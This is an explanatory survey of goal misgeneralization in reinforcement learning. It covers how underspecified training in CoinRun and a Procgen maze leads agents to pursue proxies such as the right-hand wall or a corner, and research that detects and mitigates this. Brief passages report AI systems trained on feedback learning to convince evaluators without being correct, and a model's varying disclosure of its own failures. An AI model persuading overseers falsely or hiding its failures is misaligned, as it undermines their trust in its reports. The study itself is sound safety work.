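# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents trained in underspecified environments

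## How a training environment can leave the goal undetermined

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best-known case uses the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout training, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, the agent would have received the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

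### Rewards, levels and seeds

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sometimes gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward. The total reward from one play of the game (an episode) is the return. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

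Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). One output of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, estimates future reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a reward of 10 can be good or bad depending on what was expected. PPO therefore compares each result with the critic's estimate and makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that did better than estimated, while limiting how much the policy can change in a single update.

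The games mostly come from Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In each game, a program generates the layout, the graphics and the positions of objects. Each generated instance, such as a single maze, is called a level. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to stop agents from memorizing. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. Closing the performance gap between familiar and new levels could take as many as 10,000 training levels. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels got through the first several competently, but a test on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

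Goal misgeneralization requires a skill that carries over to a new environment, and an agent that has only memorized a route has no such skill. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels by default, so their agents learned to play the games rather than memorize routes. In CoinRun, however, the coin was always at the end of the level, even though the obstacles changed from level to level.

"Seed" has two meanings in this literature. A level seed is the number from which the generator builds a level, and it determines that level completely, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out in its discussion of Procgen. A training seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the initial network weights and the levels drawn. Below, "seed" alone means a training seed.

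### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill or a bad reward

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns low reward, apparently because it is optimizing a different reward. The intended goal is the one the designer wanted and rewarded. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training.

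Many agents do badly in new environments simply because they lose the skill to act sensibly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned an agent's view of a 3D world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. If the coin is on a ledge that the agent cannot jump to, we can't infer anything about the agent's goal from its failure to collect the coin.

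Goal misgeneralization also differs from the problem of a badly written reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. The report gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system with a misspecified reward scores well for doing something unintended, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly in the new environment on the same reward it was trained on.

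"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one; the behaviour only has to look like a good solution to some task. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this exact by comparing two explanations of a path τ through the environment. Either an agent pursuing some goal produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that reacts to its observations without pursuing a goal. Averaging over possible goals gives the path a probability $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, and averaging over possible rules gives it a probability $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average.

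Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. Both results are correct, but the researchers had constructed the paths to imitate each kind of failure, so the check involved no trained network. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For their game-playing agents, they used a more informal method, proposing a goal that fitted the behaviour and acknowledging that other goals might fit it too.

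### Underspecification

The idea that training can fail to determine what a model learns is older than these experiments. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain, even with the model type and training data fixed. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. If the only equation is x + y = 10, for example, x and y could be 3 and 7, or 5 and 5. A pipeline that selects only by score will return an arbitrary one of the predictors that score well. Other researchers had already studied this as predictive multiplicity, in which several models score equally well in training but behave differently on new cases.

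D'Amour and colleagues take care to separate this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data positively favour the wrong solution. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the surgeon's judgment that the photograph might otherwise lack, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it. With a structural conflict like that, one would expect two identically trained models to show the same defect. Under underspecification a model with the right structure can score just as well as the wrong ones, and two identically trained models may go different ways. (D'Amour and colleagues went looking for such differences by changing nothing but the seed, and found them in every application they tried.)

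A training environment is underspecified if policies with different goals earn equal or nearly equal reward on its levels. Langosco and colleagues argue that the link from state to reward is underspecified in CoinRun and in their maze tasks, and that this makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable whenever the learning algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

"Underspecified" has a second technical meaning in reinforcement learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses it for an environment with free parameters that someone still has to set. A game with a level generator is underspecified in that sense even if its levels leave no doubt about the goal.

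### Distinguishing levels

Whether an environment is underspecified depends on its levels, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a way to sort those one at a time. Write θ for a level and π for a policy. Let R be the reward function of the intended goal and $\tilde R$ that of the proxy goal, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that π can expect in level θ when R does the paying. The level is non-distinguishing if

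$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In words: every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. For a constant C of zero or more, the level is C-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\not\subseteq\; \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}.$$

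In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. With C = 0, every level is either distinguishing or one where all the proxy's best policies are also best for the intended goal. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy in them loses some return, but less than C. The full term is "possibly distinguishing", because a level qualifies even if only some of the proxy's best policies do badly in it.

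A toy case illustrates the definitions. An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Every episode lasts exactly four moves, each a step left, a step right or a pause. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first enters the cell with the coin, and the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 when it first enters cell 5. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first move counts as 1 and a reward on the second as 0.9.

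In training the coin is always in cell 5, so "go to the coin" and "go right" require the same two steps and both earn 0.9. The two reward functions reward the same event, so every policy earns the same under both. "Go right" is therefore a perfect proxy, and no amount of training in this level could provide evidence against it.

Suppose the designer notices and moves the coin one cell left, to cell 4. An agent that always moves right now picks up the coin on its first move, earns the full reward of 1, and continues to cell 5. An agent that goes to the coin may stop in cell 4, and it also earns 1. An observer could tell the two agents apart, but their rewards are the same. The level is non-distinguishing because every best policy for reaching cell 5 enters cell 4 on the first move, which is enough to collect the coin.

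When the coin is in cell 1, at the far left, an agent that goes right earns 0, while one that goes to the coin earns 0.9. The agent that goes right uses two moves to reach cell 5, and its two remaining moves could only take it back to cell 3. So the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.9.

| Coin in cell | Best possible return for the coin | Return from "go right" | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
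| 5 (training) | 0.9 | 0.9 | non-distinguishing |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | non-distinguishing |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | distinguishing |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | distinguishing |

So varying the coin's position is not enough by itself to determine the goal. A designer could shuffle the coin between cells 4 and 5 for a billion episodes, and "go right" would still earn as much reward as any other policy.

Swapping the intended goal and the proxy can change whether a level is distinguishing. If the designer had wanted the agent to reach the right-hand end, with the coin as the proxy, the level with the coin in cell 4 would be distinguishing, because an agent that takes the coin and stops there never reaches the end. The rules of the episode also matter. With the original goals, if the episode ended when the agent took the coin, no policy could reach cell 5 in that level. Every policy would then score zero on the proxy, even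 one that walks left and misses the coin, so the level would technically count as distinguishing.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a stricter condition, calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. The corridor meets this condition with the coin in cell 5 but not with the coin in cell 4, because stopping in cell 4 is optimal for getting the coin but doesn't reach the end. Training on the cell 4 level still can't correct an agent that moves right, so the one-way test of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is more informative about whether training can correct the agent.

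Training may also include levels that distinguish the two goals, but only rarely. If the coin is in cell 1 in one of every hundred training levels, "go right" averages 0.891 out of a possible 0.9. It is then an imperfect proxy, meaning that it earns slightly less in training than the intended goal does. In principle, training could use this shortfall to favor the intended goal, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that is only approximately optimal can leave such a policy in place.

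### The parallel with inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers encountered a closely related problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent that already behaves optimally and tries to infer its reward function. This inference has no unique answer, for reasons that Amin and Singh (2016) divide into two classes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

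Representational unidentifiability concerns how one writes the reward down. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the best behaviour in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This class also includes a reward that is constant everywhere, which no observation can rule out because it makes all behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh regard this class as superficial. Experimental unidentifiability is the serious kind. Two rewards that really differ can both make the observed behaviour optimal in the environments seen so far, but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else.

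Their illustration is a small grid with walls, in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little as well, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The observer can't tell from this grid, but can move the walls and watch again. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who is free to design the environments can recover the reward, up to scaling and shifting, in a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. (The proof excludes the constant reward.)

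Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, when the situations that separate the proxy goal from the intended one appear only after training. In the corridor, a reward of 10 for the coin instead of 1 would only change the units. The confusion of the coin with the right-hand end is the experimental kind, and a level with the coin in cell 1 would separate the two goals, as the rearranged walls do. More data from levels with the coin in cell 5 would not. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically remain consistent with even infinite data, but that this is often harmless because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. In the corridor, it would not matter which goal the agent had learned if the coin always stayed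 in cell 5.

The parallel with inverse reinforcement learning is limited because a training run has to end with one policy, whereas an observer can keep the whole set of candidate rewards and report that the question is open. If the observer must choose, there are published rules for choosing. One that Amin and Singh describe prefers rewards that are sparse and that favour the observed actions by a wide margin. In a training run, nobody wrote down the rule that determines the final policy. It is implicit in the inductive bias of the network and training method, which is their tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

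### Two questions for every case

Every case of goal misgeneralization therefore raises the questions of which features of the training environment left the intended goal undetermined, and whether retraining with another seed produces the same wrong goal or a different one.

The coin never left cell 5, which fully answers the first question for the corridor. The second question has no answer yet. Many goals earn equal reward in the corridor, so reward alone doesn't select among them, and an agent trained there might still learn the intended goal of going to the coin. The formal results don't answer the second question either. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training strategy may output any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, then the strategy *may* output an agent that misgeneralizes. Abdel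 Sadek and colleagues likewise state that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias.

Whether an agent actually learns an unintended goal in an underspecified environment depends on the learning process. Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must diverge from the intended goal in the new environment. They think the outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, and they expect agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features or yield reward more often than the intended goal does. Shah and colleagues also cite inductive bias, along with random effects such as the initial weights.

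Repeating the training with different seeds can separate the effect of inductive bias from that of the initial weights. Runs with the same network and method share their inductive bias, but their initial weights change with the seed. If every seed produces "go right", the bias is strong, and if the seeds split, it is weak enough for chance to decide. Neither result changes whether the environment itself favours one goal. Even if a hundred corridor agents all went right, the reward for the two goals would still be identical, and a different network might make all hundred go the other way.

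Published results differ on whether the random seed affects what an agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of one of those experiments and found that changing only the seed can change an agent's preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue in new environments.

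A seed also changes many things at once, and the initial weights may not be the ones that matter. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports on a language model trained by reinforcement learning under six configurations that differed in how the hardware and software executed the run. The model solved between 33% and 46% of problems, but the rate at which it disclosed its failures ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a single configuration reproduced the result exactly. Restoring a run at step 150 and changing only the randomness in the model's later outputs also made its disclosure rates diverge. Disclosing a failure is a different behavior from running to the end of a corridor, and the solve rates were similar rather than equal, but game-playing agents should also be checked for large differences in behavior between runs with similar scores.

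The strength of a claim that training consistently produces the same goal depends on how many random seeds were tested. If one training run in ten produced a different goal, an experimenter who trained ten agents would have about a 35% chance of missing it.

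## CoinRun with the coin always at the right end

CoinRun is a platform game in the style of Sonic the Hedgehog, but much simpler. The player runs and jumps past saws, monsters and pits to reach a single coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. A level ends when the player takes the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives a reward.

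Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin. The network received one picture of the screen at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With the discount factor of 0.999 that both teams used, a coin is worth about 9.5 after 50 steps and 6.1 after 500, so an agent gets more reward by reaching the coin sooner.

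In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

### What the training levels left open

The level generator varied other features, but the player always started on the left and the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. Getting closer to the coin therefore meant moving right and getting closer to the wall.

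Training also left out information because each level ended as soon as the player touched the coin. The agent never saw anything beyond the coin, and never learned what reaching the right-hand end would be worth without one. The coin was also never behind the player. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues noticed this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) when they examined their own CoinRun network. The game keeps the player in the centre of the picture, so coins never appeared in the left half.

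All the training levels were therefore non-distinguishing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) define one reward function for getting the coin in *CoinRun* and another for reaching the right-hand end. They point out that the two are equal on every such level, so reaching the right-hand end is a perfect proxy for getting the coin.

More levels from the same generator would not have helped. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on 100 levels each, and they completed 62% and 64% of new levels. Two agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99%. But the coin was at the end of every new level too, so an agent with the wrong goal could get a nearly perfect score.

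The game's designers, Cobbe and colleagues, had already built a variant without this problem. In CoinRun-Platforms, which they describe in the same paper, several coins are scattered randomly across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack, so one that only ran to the right would miss some of the reward. They used this variant as a second test of overfitting, and they gave the agent a memory and trained it for 2 billion steps because the game is much harder.

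### Coin, wall or rightward movement

At least three goals fit the training levels: getting the coin, going to the end wall, and moving right. The test with the moved coin is evidence against the first goal, but it can't distinguish the other two, because an agent that keeps moving right also ends up at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues ran two more tests to find out what the agent had learned.

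One experiment tested the critic, which estimates future reward. It compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. If the critic had learned that the reward came from the coin, its estimates should have been low when there was no coin at the right-hand end.

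Langosco and colleagues also calculated which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence than the comparison of estimates, and the researchers treat them as such. They often found it hard to make sense of whether a pixel raised or lowered the estimate, and they allow that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the actor, which chooses the moves, on levels with an end wall that the player could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should stay there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the player was just left of the wall.

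The actor and the critic had therefore learned different things, although they share the same image-processing layers. They could differ because the trained agent chooses its moves without using the critic's output. Training also could not correct the difference, because the levels contained nothing beyond the wall. In every level, moving right was a good last move, and a nearby end wall meant that the reward was close.

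Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having its own proxy goal, but this is a looser use of "goal" than for the actor, because the critic only predicts reward. Its prediction that reward was near the wall was accurate throughout training. They also suggest that a mismatch of this kind could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. If so, fixing an agent's critic might not fix the agent. The CoinRun experiment doesn't demonstrate this, though, because its critic was also wrong.

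### Whether the agent notices the coin at all

An agent that runs to the right will hit some misplaced coins by accident. To tell whether the coin affects its behaviour, one has to know how many coins it would collect if it couldn't see them.

Shah and colleagues tested this when they repeated the experiment. They reran their agents with the coin invisible, and the average reward was nearly identical. The agents had apparently been collecting coins only when they ran into them by chance. Because the same agents played with and without a visible coin, the comparison isolates the effect of seeing it.

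Langosco and colleagues got a less clear-cut result. They calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, and their trained agent missed it less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. This suggests that the coin had some influence on the agent. Both teams' results may be right, because they used different training algorithms and the agents of Shah and colleagues had a memory.

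Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the same number of levels and steps as Langosco and colleagues used, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down.

With 50,000 levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin. The simple policy does nothing to avoid monsters or lava, so it will often die before it reaches the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's better survival plausibly explains the gap. They also show a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

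In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about what happens inside such a network. They trained another PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, and it too ignored moved coins. They then let it ask for help from an expert agent, trained on levels with moved coins, whenever its choice of action was uncertain. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin would have been in training.

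Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers that picked either the original agent or the expert to make each move. One controller received the game screen as input. It picked the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the original agent's internal representation of the screen. It picked the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin's existence.

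That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. Many of the coins in the controller's training levels were on ledges, so it may have favoured ledges because they were a good enough cue. Its failure to use information about the coin doesn't prove that the information was missing.

Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in the network they examined, in the third of the five convolutional layers that process the image. In one case, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin, and the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. So coins, or at least coins beside walls, affected this critic's estimates.

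Hilton and colleagues also explain why the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either would work about equally well in training, but the two critics would give different estimates for a coin in the middle of a level.

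The training levels determine the total value a critic should assign to the two cues, but not how to divide it between them. This could be why one critic responded to a coin-like shape while the critic of Langosco and colleagues showed no significant response to real coins. It is only a possible explanation, because the networks also differed in design and a single misread picture is much weaker evidence than an average over 950 pictures.

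### Moving the coin during training

If the fixed coin leaves the goal undetermined, moving it during training should help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. For each agent, they measured how often it missed the coin and went to the end of the level, and separately how often it died or got stuck. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often. Larger shares reduced the problem further.

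A loss of less than 1% of the reward was apparently enough to change what the agents learned. At 2%, the coin was still at the end in at least 98 of every 100 levels, and an agent that ignored coins would have collected many of the misplaced ones by accident. If it collected 59% of them, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it would have missed the coin in about 0.8% of all training levels.

This result is for one game and one training method, and 2% is not a general threshold. It does show that the network could recognize coins and steer towards them, and that PPO could find a policy that did so once the rewards favored it.

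Shah and colleagues kept all the coins near the end of the level during training, rather than putting a few anywhere in the level. The coin's horizontal position was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, with equal probability. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, including places far from any coin they had seen in training.

In the corridor from the previous section, moving the coin one cell back from the end made no difference, because an agent moving right still had to cross the coin's cell. CoinRun levels also have height, so a player can jump over a coin slightly short of the end and reach the wall without earning anything. In the *CoinRun videos* that accompany the work of Shah and colleagues, agents trained only with the coin at the end do this in the test levels, then wait at the end until time runs out and receive zero reward. An agent that did the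 same during training would lose reward.

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in a small share of training levels, while Shah and colleagues frequently moved it a short distance. Neither experiment had to train agents often on every coin position. In both, an agent could reach the right-hand end of some training levels and still lose reward.

### Two reward functions from the same training rewards

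Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any rewards in levels where the coin had been moved. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), starts with pictures of the ordinary training levels and a record of which situations earned a reward. It then explores 50 of these new levels, mostly by moving right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 steps of each.

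ACE produced two candidate reward functions from this material, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Both were consistent with the training rewards. The pictures from the new levels helped to separate the candidates, because the coin and the right-hand end were now in different places, but they did not show which one the designer wanted.

A person had to identify the correct candidate reward. ACE can show them two pictures, one that scores highly under each candidate, and they pick the one that shows the right outcome, which provides a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidates without a person's answer.

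| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, without a human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, with one human answer | 71.70% |

The ACE agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent was stuck against the wall. It still failed to collect the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

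There are good reasons to be cautious about these results as evidence for the method. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues describe what goes into it and what comes out but not how it forms its two candidates. The paper also comes from the vendor. Two of its authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, founded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that the company had a patent pending and had just raised $730,000. (Kahn also compares the ordinary agent with one "performing random actions", but all the actions of the simple policy go right. An agent that moved in random directions would be a much weaker baseline.)

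These doubts don't affect the figures for the ordinary agent and the simple policy, which don't depend on ACE. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with a small amount of tuning compared with training from scratch. The ACE agent's extra 100,000 steps were 0.05% of the original 200 million. If the ACE result holds up, the ordinary agent already had most of the skill it needed to collect more coins but had not learned to pursue them.

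### Repeating the training

It is still unclear whether another training run would produce the same wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour but don't give the number of seeds behind it. If they used only three, we could learn very little about rare exceptions from their results.

The replication by Shah and colleagues used ten seeds, and they report only the average result. The average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it is unlikely that several of the ten agents had learned to seek the coin, though a single exception might have gone unnoticed. For example, suppose that agents that run right collect the coin in 60% of levels, and that an agent that seeks the coin always gets it. One coin-seeking agent among the ten would raise the average reward from 6.0 to 6.4, and the gain would disappear when the coin became invisible.

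"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also tests an agent that Hilton and colleagues had trained and published for a different purpose. In levels with moved coins, that agent behaved like the paper's own: it went to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it ran into it. Hilton and colleagues had also used PPO, but with a different network and about 2 billion training steps, ten times as many. The extra training had not corrected the goal, as one would expect if nothing in the training levels distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end.

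The check's one flaw is that it changed more than the coin's position. Hilton and colleagues trained the network on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the player's speed as two small shaded squares in the corner of the picture. The levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which doesn't have the squares. The network still reached the end of the levels, so the missing squares can't have damaged its skills very much, but they might have affected how it responded to the coin.

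Armstrong and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues also trained agents that ignored the coin. Together with the ten seeds of Shah and colleagues and the published network, that makes thirteen training runs outside the original experiment, with no reported exception. If one run in ten produced a coin-seeking agent, there would still be about a 25% chance of seeing none in thirteen runs. The runs also differed in their networks and training algorithms, so they are better evidence that the failure doesn't depend on the details of one training set-up than that it happens with every seed.

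It is also unclear whether all these agents learned the same wrong goal. The evidence that the actor moves right, rather than towards the wall, comes from the test in which the player could pass through the wall. The 114 cases in that test were episodes, not separately trained agents, and Langosco and colleagues don't report how the result varied with the seed. In the other teams' tests, agents passed the coin and ended up at a solid wall, which either goal would produce. Another seed might have produced an actor that moves towards the wall instead, and those tests would not have revealed the difference.

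## A maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner

An agent can reach the end of a CoinRun level by moving right and getting past the obstacles, but in a maze it has to find its way to a particular place. Langosco and colleagues used a maze to test whether an agent would learn to seek a place instead of the object that had always been there during training.

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The standard game puts the cheese on a random square. Following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, they put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they tested the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

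The walls differed from maze to maze, so the agent had to learn to find routes, and it kept that skill in the test. But the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The mazes have no loops, as Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, so only one direct path leads from the mouse to any square. The path to the cheese was therefore also the path to the corner, and both goals earned the same reward. This made every training maze non-distinguishing and the corner a perfect proxy for the cheese.

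The maze agent sees the whole maze at every step, whereas the CoinRun agent sees only the part of the level around it, so the coin comes into view late. In the test, the maze agent went to the corner even though the cheese had been in view from the start.

### Cheese in a larger corner region

If the fixed location caused the failure, varying it a little might help. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese on a random square within a region in the upper right corner, using regions from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

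This result is surprising because the corner was now an imperfect proxy for the cheese. If the region is 5 squares wide, an agent that goes to the corner and stays there will miss some of the cheese and lose reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the levels sharply reduced the failure. The difference may be that those coins could be anywhere in the level, whereas the cheese was always inside its region.

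This restriction also makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that follows the rule "go to the cheese if it is in the region, and otherwise go to the corner" earns the full reward in every training maze, whatever the size of the region. This rule is a perfect proxy, even though "go to the corner" is not. The experiment therefore shows that agents can rely on location when always going to the corner would earn less reward, but it doesn't show that they lost any reward by relying on location.

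### What steers a trained maze agent

Mini and colleagues studied what one of these agents did when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese in a region 5 squares wide in the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that region and the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. They call the square where the paths split the decision square.

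The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it didn't simply ignore the cheese as the agent trained in the fixed-corner mazes had. In the rest, it often went to the corner instead and sometimes reached neither.

Three distances helped to predict what it would do:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
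- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was large. A statistical model that used all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

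The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese should not matter to an agent that maximizes reward, because only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives. Mini and colleagues suggest that the agent is drawn to cheese that looks close. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two influences. Team members Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner describe it as weak in a follow-up analysis that addresses the overlap between the measurements.

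Mini and colleagues also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values appear where the cheese is. To test whether the agent uses these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

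Raising a single value in one channel often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the path to the upper right corner. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse still usually went to the upper right.

They could also change the two influences separately. They measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity. When they subtracted that difference while the agent was running, it mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar difference for an open path to the extreme upper right made the agent more likely to go there, and making both changes at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

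This agent had information about where the cheese was and used it, but the corner also influenced its moves. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues concluded that their agent's representation didn't capture the coin at all. The difference makes sense, because the maze agent had to locate the cheese within the region during training, whereas the CoinRun agent never had to locate the coin.

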